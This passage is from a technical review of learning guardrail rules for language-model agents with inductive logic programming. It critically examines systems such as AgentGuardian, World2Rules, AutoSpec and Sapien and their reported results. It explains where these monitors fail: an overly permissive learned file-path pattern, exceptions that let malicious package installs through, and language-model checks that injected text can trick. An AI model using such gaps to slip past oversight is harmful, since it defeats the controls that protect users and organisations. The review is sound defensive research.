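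An ILP learner could be made similarly cautious. FastLAS lets the user define the score, so the hospital could add a penalty of 0.001 for every request that a rule would grant but the log does not contain. The added penalty would be 195 for the first rule and only 15 for the second, so the learner would choose the second. Calculating these penalties requires a count of all possible requests. An agent's tool calls often contain free text, so the number of possible calls has no practical limit, and somebody would have to decide which unseen calls to count.

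### Learning what an agent normally does

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys where the access policies for language-model agents come from. Developers write some by hand, and software derives others from policy documents, task descriptions or users' preferences. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the policy from the agent's recorded behaviour.

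AgentGuardian learns only from allowed examples and does not use ILP. During a trial period, users give the agent ordinary tasks, and the system assumes that everything it records is legitimate. From these records, it builds a graph of the order in which the agent used its tools, and any order not in the graph counts as a violation. It also limits each tool's inputs. For text, it groups similar calls and finds common beginnings and endings, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges the results into a few patterns. For numbers such as processing time, it uses the range it observed.

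Abaev and colleagues print the policy that the system learned for a research agent's file-reading tool. It allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, the hours in which the agent happened to read files during the trial. The file path must match this pattern:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

As printed, the pattern accepts `./payroll/salaries.txt`, although the paper describes it as limiting the agent to text files in the folders "Cars" and "AI". The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the last one, `[^\s]*`, matches any characters other than spaces. An engineer can fix this by deleting a few characters, but only after noticing the mistake, which the paper's description does not mention.

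Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each application, the system learned from 60 ordinary tasks before they tested it on another 40 ordinary tasks and 10 misleading ones. In total, it caught 18 of the 20 misleading tasks and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. Half of these false alarms came from unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest came from workflows that had not occurred in the tasks it had learned from.

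In another six ordinary tasks, the agent's language model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and the system flagged it. Abaev and colleagues do not count these as false alarms. That seems fair because the calls were wrong, but the users still did not get what they asked for.

The catch rate is uncertain. With only 20 misleading tasks, 18 catches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Some of the tasks were also easy to catch, such as one with the malformed email address `gracewilson@@mail`. A valid address belonging to an attacker would be harder. The ordinary tasks include a Gmail address, and a pattern that describes only the text of an address cannot distinguish the user's Gmail account from somebody else's. A rule that relates the call to the user's request could do so:

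```
forbidden(A) :- sends(A, D, R), not named_by_user(R).
```

AgentGuardian also permitted too much when it had little data. With ten examples, its pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text, whereas 60 examples produced a much narrower pattern. The safe action-model learner of Juba and colleagues instead permits too little.

### From incident reports to runway rules

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) is the most developed use of ILP on safety incidents. The system is designed to learn which situations on an airport's runways are dangerous. It takes forbidden examples from written incident and crash reports, and allowed examples from recordings of normal aircraft movements.

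Suppose a report describes an aircraft, n1, that crossed runway 31L while another, n2, was landing on it. The system first adds information about the airport, such as its runway numbers and layout. A language model then turns the report into facts and a forbidden example:

```
cross_runway(n1, r31l).    landing_runway(n2, r31l).
collision(n1, n2).
```

The predicate `collision` covers crashes, potential collisions and cases where two aircraft came too close. The model may use only predicates from an expert-written list. If its output fails a check for form and meaning, the model gets up to three attempts before the system discards the report. For normal traffic, a model that can read images does the same job on airport pictures with the aircraft's paths drawn on them.

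The system then combines the reports in three stages:

1. It pairs each report with one normal scene and runs Popper on the pair. If Popper finds no rule that separates the two, the system discards the pair.
2. It adds the surviving pairs one at a time, in the order of the reports' dates, and runs Popper again on everything collected so far. It keeps a new pair only if some set of rules still fits every example perfectly. Otherwise it removes examples from the new pair until the rest fit, or drops the pair altogether.
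3. It deletes rules with little support. A rule must catch at least 20% as many forbidden examples as the rule that catches the most.

The second stage treats data it has already accepted as more reliable than new data. If the language model misreads an early report, the system may later reject correct reports because they conflict with the misreading. If it rejects too many, it starts again with the reports in a random order, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

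The third stage can delete rules about rare accidents. For example, if the best-supported rule catches 60 incidents, the stage deletes a rule that catches 11 real ones. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting rules cannot create false alarms on the training data, but they note that the remaining rules may no longer catch every incident. For an agent that can delete databases, sending the rules about rare accidents to a human reviewer would be safer than discarding them.

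From 300 reports, World2Rules learned 15 rules. One of them covers the example above:

```
collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).
```

Two aircraft are in danger of colliding if one is landing on a runway and the other is crossing the same runway. The repeated V2 requires the runway to be the same, because one aircraft can safely cross a runway while another lands elsewhere. The rule doesn't refer to time, so the facts must describe a single moment. If they covered a whole day, the rule would match an aircraft that crossed the runway hours before the landing. Wang and colleagues list the lack of temporal reasoning as a limitation.

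### How strong is the runway result?

Wang and colleagues tested the rules learned by World2Rules on 38 runway scenarios, 28 of them real incidents and ten constructed to represent common dangers. The scenarios contained 44 forbidden and 44 allowed examples. World2Rules had an F1 of 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o, which wrote rules directly from the reports, and 50.8% for a single run of ILP on all the extracted data.

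World2Rules raised no false alarms and caught 39 of the 44 forbidden examples (88.6% recall). When it learned from only ten reports, it caught 16 (36.4%). The single run of ILP also raised no false alarms, but its F1 corresponds to only 15 catches, even though it had 300 reports. Filtering out inconsistent data therefore made a large difference. However, Wang and colleagues do not describe any of the variants as an ILP learner that tolerates wrong labels, as ILASP and MaxSynth do. Such a learner might have closed part of the gap without all the filtering.

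The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence that ILP beats language models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models existed by the time the paper appeared. It also received none of the normal scenes and had no solver to check its rules. The 23.6-point gap therefore reflects differences in data and checking as well as method. A current model with the same data and checks might do much better.

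The small test also leaves the error rates uncertain. Catching 39 of 44 is compatible with a true recall between about 75% and 96%, and the range should be somewhat wider because some examples come from the same scenario. The absence of false alarms doesn't show that their rate is negligible. A rule set that wrongly flagged 1% of normal situations would still have a 64% chance of raising no false alarms in 44 examples, but it would raise about 100 at an airport with 10,000 normal encounters.

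People also prepared the facts for the test scenarios by hand, without the language or image models, so the test measures how good the rules are when the facts are correct. In use, a system would have to work out from live data which aircraft is landing and which is crossing, and any errors would add to the five misses.

To check that the vocabulary could express every test scenario, Wang and colleagues wrote a set of rules by hand with the same predicates. Ten of the vocabulary's 13 entries describe aircraft and runways, and the other three only name the danger to be predicted and label the examples. The ten descriptive entries were enough for the handwritten rules to classify all 88 examples correctly, so the five misses come from the learning process or its training data, not from missing predicates.

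It is also unclear whether learning was necessary for the perfect score, because a person who knows runway safety might write good rules with ten predicates fairly quickly. The hand-built set doesn't settle this, since it was made to confirm that the scenarios could be represented, and Wang and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a baseline. A fair test would have an expert write rules from the same 300 reports, without seeing the test scenarios, and would compare both the errors and the hours of work.

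## How well has it worked on language-model agents?

AutoSpec, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, appears to be the only system so far that applies ILP to the actions of language-model agents. It starts from safety rules written by experts and edits them to fit labelled traces. In small tests, the edited rules were much more accurate than the originals. The headline scores are probably too high, because they do not seem to come from traces kept back for testing. A separate test on such traces still gave good results for code and weaker ones for household robots. ILP does less in AutoSpec than in the systems described so far, because it picks out useful predicates and other code writes the rules.

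### The rules AutoSpec starts from

Experts write the starting rules in AgentSpec, a small language for agent guardrails. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a list of conditions to check and a response. This one guards bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The guardrail checks the rule before each transfer and requires the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules can stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider. A predicate such as `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary Python function. Checking predicates took one to three milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs took 10 to 25 seconds.

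Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote 25 rules for a coding agent and tested them on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 750 instructions to do something risky, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it did not measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work. Rules for household robots stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

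Such rules depend on specific tool names. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools caught almost no attacks on another, because a rule about sending Slack messages does not match a function that sends email. Someone therefore has to keep revising the rules as the agent changes, which AutoSpec is meant to automate.

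### How AutoSpec edits a rule

AutoSpec adapts counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). In CEGIS, one program proposes a solution and another, the checker, looks for a case where it fails. That case, the counterexample, becomes a constraint on the next proposal, and the loop ends when the checker finds no more failures. Popper's loop is similar. A solution that passes a CEGIS checker is normally correct for all possible inputs, because the checker covers them all. AutoSpec's checker only replays labelled traces, so a rule that passes may still fail on a new trace.

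Each round has five steps:

1. Replay every labelled trace. The rules classify a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it.
2. Collect the misses and the false alarms.
3. Ask ILASP for the simplest combination of predicates that holds in every missed trace and in none of the wrongly flagged ones.
4. Build edits to the rules from the predicates in that combination.
5. Score each edited rule set on all the labelled traces. Keep the best one if it beats the current rules, and otherwise stop.

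Ma and colleagues say explicitly that ILP "does not write rules". The code that does the writing has four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Effect on the rules | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | a rule fires less often | false alarms |
| Add an exception | a rule fires less often | false alarms |
| Drop a condition | a rule fires more often | misses |
| Add a rule | more actions are covered | misses |

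The program can also make several edits in a row, for example when adding a rule that catches a missed trace would cause false alarms if it were the only edit. It never changes a rule's trigger.

ILASP receives only the traces that the current rules get wrong, which keeps its task small. Its answer may therefore be wrong about traces that the rules already classify correctly. For example, a predicate that holds in the only missed trace might also hold in 50 safe traces that the rules rightly allow. The scoring in step 5 would reveal this because it uses all the traces.

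AutoSpec ranks rule sets by F1 and breaks ties by precision, which favours rules that let more through. Suppose that, out of 20 unsafe traces, one rule set catches 15 with no false alarms and another catches 18 with four false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.857, so AutoSpec would choose the first, even though it misses five unsafe traces and the second misses only two. A company that cares more about misses would have to change the score, as MaxSynth's weights allow.

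Ma and colleagues also claim that no single edit can improve the final rules. This does not follow from the method, because the program only tries edits built from the predicates that ILASP suggested. In the robot experiment, the search also reached its five-round limit while the score was still rising.

### A network rule over two rounds

The paper's running example has ten unsafe traces, 15 safe ones and a single starting rule that forbids every network call.

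In the first round, AutoSpec finds nine false alarms, all involving package managers, which download and install software. The predicate `is_pkg_mgr` holds in these traces, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception. Precision rises to 0.75, and the rules now catch nine of the ten unsafe traces, which implies that three false alarms remain.

In the second round, AutoSpec turns to the one unsafe trace that the rules still miss. A script stole credentials and sent them out through a separate process, which the predicate for network calls did not detect. ILASP finds that `rd_cred` (the agent reads credentials) and `ext_host` (it contacts an outside computer) set this trace apart from the false alarms. AutoSpec adds a rule with both conditions and stops. In the notation used so far, the result is

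```
forbidden(E) :- net_call(E), not is_pkg_mgr(E).
forbidden(E) :- rd_cred(E), ext_host(E).
```

The rules now catch all ten unsafe traces. If the new rule adds no false alarms, they still block three of the 15 safe ones.

The exception also lets a package manager install malicious software, and untrusted installation is one of RedCode-Exec's risk categories. None of the ten unsafe traces seems to involve this, so nothing in the examples would lead a learner to narrow the exception.

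The new rule has a more basic problem. The paper requires all the conditions of a rule to hold on the same event, and ILASP's combinations have to meet the same requirement. But the paper also says that in the stolen-credentials trace the two predicates hold "at different steps". If T is a trace and I and J are events in it, the difference is between these two statements:

```
unsafe(T) :- holds(T, I, rd_cred), holds(T, I, ext_host).
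unsafe(T) :- holds(T, I, rd_cred), holds(T, J, ext_host).
```

Only the two-event version matches the trace. AutoSpec's definitions correspond to the one-event version, so the learned rule would miss the theft it was learned from. Catching that theft would require a handwritten predicate that checks earlier steps.

The example also lists two package-manager scripts as false alarms in the second round, although the exception from the first round should already have let them through. These inconsistencies may be mistakes in the explanation and not in the software. Even so, the only worked example of ILP on an agent's tool calls does not show that AutoSpec can learn a rule about a combination of steps.

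### What the traces contain

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 traces, each of which people had labelled safe or unsafe as a whole.

The code set has 191 traces from agents that run Python. The 91 unsafe ones come from RedCode-Exec, with up to four from each of its 25 risk categories. The language model GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe ones from prompts for harmless operations that resemble the unsafe categories "but avoid triggering security predicates". This makes the task easier, because AutoSpec builds its rules from the same kind of predicates. The expert rules flagged at least 31 of the safe traces, so some must still trigger such predicates. But developers doing harmless work would not avoid them on purpose. For example, a developer who deletes an old build folder uses the same destructive command as an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

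Code traces have 1.4 events on average, so more than half of them must have only one. Traces this short can hardly test rules about combinations of steps, and they are little help in estimating how often the rules would interrupt a long session. A rule that wrongly fires on 1% of harmless events would flag about 1.4% of harmless traces of this length, but it would interrupt 87% of 200-call sessions at least once.

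The robot set has 100 traces from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and 52 of them are unsafe. The traces are longer, averaging 5.1 events. GPT-5.1-Codex controlled the robot through 16 basic actions such as finding, picking up and slicing. Reviewers labelled a trace unsafe if, for example, the robot approached a danger zone without precautions, handled a fragile object too forcefully or carried liquid near electronics. The learner's predicates include `near_danger_zone`, `handling_fragile_object` and `carrying_liquid`, so it was partly recovering labelling criteria that were already built into its vocabulary.

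The paper presents AutoSpec as a way to use the approvals and refusals that users give while an agent works, but the experiments did not use any. They also did not include deliberately wrong labels, although real approvals contain many mistakes. ILASP can tolerate wrong labels if the user sets penalties, but the paper describes a search for predicates that fit every counterexample exactly.

### The headline results

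Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the unedited expert rules and with a language model that was given five safe and five unsafe traces as examples and then classified the rest. They also tested two weaker versions of AutoSpec. One ranks predicates by how many traces they cover instead of using ILASP, and the other tries random edits.

| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Robot: precision | Robot: recall | Robot: F1 |
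|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

For code, the expert rules caught nearly every unsafe trace but raised 31 false alarms. For robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe traces. AutoSpec reduced the false alarms for code to two, with no misses, and the misses for robots to three, with four false alarms.

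The robot baseline is surprisingly weak. Its expert rules caught only a third of the unsafe traces, whereas Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that AgentSpec rules stopped every hazard on tasks from the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they used a newer language model and their own definition of "unsafe", and their rules may have been different. Whatever the reason, part of AutoSpec's gain on robots comes from starting with rules that worked poorly on these traces.

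The classifier is not a strong baseline either. It had ten labelled traces to learn from, while AutoSpec could use its whole training set, and the paper does not say which language model the classifier used. Ten practitioners preferred AutoSpec's rules to the classifier's explanations, which bears on whether people can read and correct such rules.

### Checking the table

According to the paper, AutoSpec learned its rules from one part of the data and this test used another, but the error counts do not fit that description.

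For code, the expert rules missed one unsafe trace and had a recall of 0.974, or 37 out of 38, so the test contained 38 unsafe traces. The results for the classifier and both weaker versions of AutoSpec also imply 38. AutoSpec had no misses, two false alarms and a precision of 0.960, or 48 out of 50, which implies 48 unsafe traces. Its row therefore seems to come from a different set of traces than the other four. On 38 unsafe traces, two false alarms would give a precision of 0.950 and an F1 of 0.974, so the effect on the score would be small. The larger problem is that it is unclear which traces AutoSpec was tested on.

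The robot rows are consistent with one another, but each includes all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset. A separate training portion would have contained only safe traces, so AutoSpec would have had no misses to learn from. More likely, it learned from at least some of the traces it was tested on.

The paper's other experiments suggest the same thing. In a separate analysis, Ma and colleagues tracked AutoSpec's score on its own training traces from round to round. For robots, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.933, which are exactly the "held-out" scores of the expert rules and AutoSpec, respectively. For code, the training run ended at 0.980, again matching AutoSpec's "held-out" score, although it started from a different rule. Scores on unseen traces are unlikely to match training scores to three decimal places in both sets by chance.

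The paper also reports a test with a clear division, in which AutoSpec learned from a random 70% of the traces and then judged the other 30%:

| Traces | F1 on the 70% | F1 on the 30% | Precision on the 30% | Recall on the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These are the safer figures to quote. The code test had about 57 traces, and a recall of 0.917 most likely means that the rules caught 22 of 24 unsafe ones. That result is compatible with a true recall of about 73% to 99%. The rules raised no false alarms on the roughly 33 safe traces, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%.

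The robot result is less reassuring than its F1 score makes it look. With 30 test traces, only two sets of counts give a precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.889. The rules either caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and wrongly flagged four of 12 safe ones, or caught eight of nine and wrongly flagged two of 21. A random 30% of the traces should contain about 16 unsafe ones, so the first is much more likely. In that case, the rules would have stopped a third of the safe household tasks.

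On these figures, AutoSpec no longer beats the classifier on robots, where the classifier's F1 was 0.881. The comparison is rough, because the classifier was tested on a different selection of traces. For code, AutoSpec's 0.957 is still well above the classifier's 0.813. Both of AutoSpec's scores remain far above those of the expert rules, so the edits probably improved the rules. None of these tests ran the rules on a working agent.

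### How much did ILP contribute?

Ma and colleagues report that ILP made F1 up to 4.8 times higher. That figure comes from the code traces used for learning, where F1 was 0.980 with ILP and 0.203 without it. As a stress test, both runs started from a rule that never fired. Without ILP, the search found no improvement after two rounds and stopped.

The robot runs started the search from the expert rules, which is closer to AutoSpec's intended use. In those runs, F1 reached 0.933 with ILP and 0.758 without it. The run with ILP took 12 seconds on a laptop, compared with four seconds for the run without it.

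ILP was not enough by itself. When the researchers allowed only one edit at a time on the code traces, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.72, even with ILASP choosing the predicates. AutoSpec also has a step that adds narrow rules for the remaining misses, which mostly saved time. Without it, F1 was still 0.97, but AutoSpec had to test 677 candidate rule sets instead of 319.

The main results table also shows a large benefit from ILP for code, with an F1 of 0.980 compared with 0.480 without it. The lower score is hard to interpret. It is worse than that of the expert rules the search started from, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training traces. But the precision and recall they report for those traces, 1.0 and 0.316, are identical to the test results, and an overfitted program would do better in training than in the test. The search also keeps an edit only if the training score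 rises, so the expert rules must have scored no more than 0.480 in training. They scored 0.698 in the test, and two random parts of the same data are very unlikely to differ so much.

The experiments also compare ILP only with weak alternatives. An obvious test would be to have ILASP learn the complete rule set from all the labelled traces. AutoSpec had between 16 and 24 predicates for each set. With 24, there are 17,344 possible rules of one to three conditions, including negated conditions, and ILASP can list that many. Ma and colleagues reasonably prefer edits because they keep the experts' work and let a reviewer trace every change, but ILP can already make small revisions to existing rules itself, using the method of Corapi and colleagues. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell whether the extra program around ILASP makes the rules better or worse.

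An ordinary decision tree would be another useful comparison. AutoSpec's predicates are yes-or-no properties of single events, and most code traces have only one event, so each of those traces is close to a row in a table. Ma and colleagues object that a tree does not produce AgentSpec rules with triggers and responses. ILASP does not produce them either, and the code that turns its suggestions into rules could do the same for a tree's branches. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model proposes the changes to the rules, tested two conventional rule learners on agent actions, but no ILP system. The evidence that ILP is good at finding rules for agents therefore comes from one comparison with a simple ranking of predicates, on data that makes no use of ILP's ability to handle relations.

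### Has anyone repeated or extended the work?

By early October 2026, no other group appeared to have repeated the AutoSpec experiments or published criticism of them. Nguyen and colleagues say they are, to their knowledge, the first to study how formal guardrails can keep developing from feedback during use, and they do not cite AutoSpec.

The closest work using ILP addresses other problems. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) checks a language model's reasoning, not its actions. Popper learns a table of how relations combine (one entry might be that a mother's brother is an uncle), and a program then checks the reasoning steps for contradictions with the table. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error.

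Other groups turn agents' mistakes into rules by different means. *AgentGuard* (2026) converts problems found in coding agents' traces into rules that state when they apply, what the agent should avoid and what it should do instead. In *MetaAct* (2026), a language model fills in a fixed template after a failure, and a compiler turns the template into an executable check. The system then validates the check by replaying past runs. It does not cover failures that fit none of its templates, much as AutoSpec cannot write a rule without a suitable predicate.

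The AutoSpec paper does not link to its code, so outsiders cannot easily find out which traces produced which row of the results. Another group could rebuild the experiment from the two benchmarks and AgentSpec, which is open source. The group would have to generate and label its own safe code traces, and could take these from ordinary programming work.

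## Who supplies the vocabulary when tasks are in natural language?

The ILP systems described so far, including AutoSpec and the World2Rules system of Wang and colleagues, used ready-made predicates. ILP only combines predicates into rules. A person or a program must first decide which predicates exist and then, for every action, which of them are true. When users give an agent its tasks in ordinary language, making these decisions can be harder than learning the rule.

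### "Send the draft to the team"

Suppose Dana, who works on a product launch, types "send the draft to the team". The agent proposes the call `send_file(file="launch_v3.docx", to="launch-all")`, where `launch-all` is a mailing list. The company wants confidential documents to stay within the team that works on them:

```
forbidden(A) :- sends(A, D, L), on_list(P, L), confidential(D),
                requested_by(A, U), not on_team(P, U).
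```

An action is forbidden if it sends a confidential document to a list that includes anyone outside the requesting user's team. Applying this rule and the company's other rules about sending requires answers to several questions.

| Question | Where the answer is | Does it take judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Which file goes to which list? | the call's arguments | no |
| Who is on the list? | the mail system | no |
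| Is this the draft Dana meant? | the conversation and the folder | yes, if there are several versions |
| Who is on the team? | the staff directory | yes, if the team is informal or includes contractors |
| Is the draft confidential? | its marking or its text | yes, if nobody has marked it |
| Did Dana ask for this? | her messages | yes, if her wording is vague |
| May Dana release the draft? | the company's permissions | no, if the company records them |

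The tool call contains only the first answer. The last two questions are both about authorisation, but they need different evidence. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system for keeping agents within written policies. The system accepts a user's word as evidence of the user's own choices and consent, but it requires a tool result to confirm any other condition in the policy. By this standard, Dana's message proves that she wants to send the draft, but the guardrail still has to look up whether she is allowed to.

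### Predicates written as code

Code works well for facts that already have a fixed form. A developer can write a function that looks up each recipient in the staff directory. A typed tool interface, which gives every argument a name and a type, supplies `sends(A, D, L)` with almost no extra work. But the type only specifies that `file` holds a file name, so it does not help determine whether the file is confidential.

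Exact code can also fail over small differences in wording. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a policy for each task, including predicates in Python, before the agent starts work. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the tools' documentation. In one example, a predicate fails because it looks for "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, while the database has "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks such as banking and travel booking, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model.

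Code cannot answer some questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, a Sapien predicate asks a language model one yes-or-no question and shows it only the texts it needs. The model can still answer wrongly, and instructions in the texts can trick it. Sapien limits the damage by using such a predicate only to narrow a permission. If the model wrongly approves the summary, the policy still allows only one email to one named address. In their security test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent and fooled every such check. The policies still ruled out 93–95% of the AgentDojo attacks.

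The same kind of predicate is riskier in a ban. The rule for Dana's company blocks a message only if `confidential(D)` holds, so if misleading text in a document causes the model to answer "no", the message isn't blocked. Predicates that a language model judges are therefore safer as an extra requirement for a permission than as the trigger for a ban.

### A language model that reads the events

A language model can also read each event and write down all the facts, as in World2Rules. Its accuracy depends heavily on the text. In *Plant Memory* (2026), which extracts facts from maintenance orders, hand-written rules identified the type of failure correctly in 88.9% of 399 orders, compared with 55.4% for the language model gpt-oss-120b. The model often took the label "Preventive" literally and recorded real wear failures as planned work. When the researchers let it overrule the hand-written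 rules, 99 failures disappeared from the data, and the accuracy of later diagnoses fell from 82.1% to 75.0%, a difference of only two answers on a 28-question test. The orders were synthetic, and the hand-written rules would probably do worse on the abbreviations used in a real factory.

Researchers have also measured how accurately language models perform a related task, translating sentences into formal rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports 31 errors in a model's output for 714 sentences about access rights. A second check flagged 73 of the sentences for human review. These contained 24 of the errors, and the other seven were in sentences that nobody reviewed. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports much worse results. Of 3,000 translations into logic by language models, 1,288 were malformed and only 692 matched the reference.

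The remaining 1,020 translations are more dangerous because any program that reads logic will reject a malformed statement but accept a well-formed one with the wrong meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common mistakes, including adding or removing a "not", confusing "all" with "some", and dropping a condition. Each of these could turn a ban on sending confidential drafts into a different rule that is still well-formed.

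### A language model that writes the vocabulary

Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, give the language model more to do. Their system works in three stages:

1. One copy of the model, the Actor, reads some example texts and proposes predicates, the types of their arguments and limits on the length of rules. Another copy, the Critic, looks for missing, redundant and irrelevant predicates, and a program checks the syntax. This continues for up to five rounds.
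2. A third copy, the Translator, turns every text into facts that use these predicates.
3. MaxSynth learns the rules from the facts.

The system had to recover hidden rules in two invented tasks. In Shoes, it had to learn which shoes suit a business occasion from descriptions of their colour, material, style, price and comfort. In Zendo, it had to learn rules that involve relations between objects, because each example contains several coloured pieces that may touch each other. The main test used 100 descriptions per dataset, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues repeated this test on three generated datasets and with four language models.

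| Method | Shoes, accuracy | Zendo, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language models write the vocabulary, ILP learns the rules | 88% | 77–81% |
| Language model writes rules as program code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| Language model writes rules in English and applies them | 52–83% | 47–73% |

The ranges cover the different language models. The method that writes code failed completely with one of them, so its ranges cover three.

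ILP helped on the relational task, but writing code worked better when a few properties of one object were enough. The ILP results also varied least between models. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because three tests of 20 examples give only 60 cases, and some reported accuracies, such as 81.3%, are impossible with that number.

The texts were also much easier to read than an agent's log. Yang and colleagues generated them by inserting facts into sentence templates, so the facts that a shoe is black, formal and made of leather appear explicitly in its description. The Translator only had to recover those facts. Dana's draft, by contrast, may not contain the word "confidential". Yang and colleagues name richer and more ambiguous text as an open question.

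### Rule shapes from a model that sees pictures

In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a model that takes images as well as text as input. The model lists facts about each picture, then generates candidate rules. Their method keeps only the shape of those rules. For example, if the model generates "dogs are blue", the method keeps "? are ?", and an ILP system called Metagol may fill the gaps to make "cats are yellow". Metagol then has only a small number of rule shapes to search, even if the model's own rule was wrong.

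The main test used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes whose classes follow rules such as "contains a grey sphere and a red cube". The system classified 82% of the test images correctly. The same language model scored 52% when it classified the images directly, and 36% when it reasoned step by step without ILP. NEUMANN, another logic-based system, reached 97% with a vision component already trained on this kind of scene and 68% without that training. This drop shows how much a rule learner's accuracy depends on the component that supplies its facts.

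ILP helped much less on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. GPT-4o solved 37 of 400 puzzles (9.25%) by reasoning in steps and 41 (10.25%) with ILP added.

Peng and colleagues also counted the model's mistakes about the scenes. When a scene's rule depended on three facts, the model left out a needed fact in 50% of cases, added unnecessary ones in 86% and got a fact wrong in 28%. The full system corrected all the wrong facts but only 36% of the omissions. When the rule depended on five facts, it corrected 13% of the omissions.

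These corrections depend on labels. If no rule fits the labelled pictures, the system treats this as a sign that a fact may be wrong and queries the model about each fact separately. A guardrail could do this while it learns from old traces, but a new call has no label to reveal a misread fact. The CLEVR-Hans result also benefited from voting, because the system learned rules from up to 60 small groups of pictures per class and kept the most common rule, whereas a guardrail has to judge each call on its own.

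### Predicates that the learner invents

ILP systems can also define new predicates from existing ones, such as `identified` in the rule about opening a customer's order. There are many possible definitions, and language models may be able to shorten the search for useful ones. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had language models propose definitions, ran each one on labelled examples in Prolog, and returned the results to the models for up to three rounds. Aleph then learned the rules.

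The task was to learn nine kinds of poker hand, such as a pair or a flush. To keep prior knowledge of poker from helping the models, the researchers presented each hand as a train and each card as a carriage. A trial counted as a success only if the system found exactly the right rule.

| Who invents the predicates | Success |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Aleph alone) | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Language model, unchecked | 58% of trials |
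| Language model that criticises its own work | 73% of trials |
| Language model with checks in Prolog | 80% of trials |

Aleph's zero makes ILP look weaker than it is, because a pair is two different cards of the same rank and Aleph had no predicate for "different". Anyone who knows ILP could have added one in a line. The comparison between the language-model rows is more informative. It suggests that running a definition on real examples is a better check than asking the model to reconsider.

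Even a learner that is good at inventing predicates can only define them from the facts it has. From `on_list` and `on_team`, it could define "everyone on the list is on the team", but it could not define `confidential` unless other facts about the document were enough to determine it.

Predicates that an ILP system invents also have no meaningful names, which makes the rules harder to understand and debug. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses language models to name them. Names also help when a language model writes the rules. In *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), three models solved all 30 standard ILP tasks with or without seeing the predicates' names, but they needed an average of 1.9 to 2.6 attempts without the names, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 with them. However, a convincing name can hide a bad definition. A predicate called `has_consent` might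 check only that the user has sent a message.

### How reading errors carry over

Suppose a ban has three conditions, and the program that reads events gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). With six conditions, that falls to 74%. If the errors are not independent, it could get all three right in anywhere from 85% to 95% of cases.

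Reading errors weaken a ban mainly by causing misses. All three conditions hold in a forbidden call, and the ban misses the call if the reader overlooks any of them, which happens 14% of the time. If one condition is false in an allowed call, a false alarm requires the reader to get that condition wrong and the other two right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95², or 4.5%. If two conditions are false, the probability is only 0.2%. Each condition that a learner adds to prevent false alarms therefore gives the reader another chance to miss a forbidden call. In a permission, reading errors mainly block calls that should go ahead.

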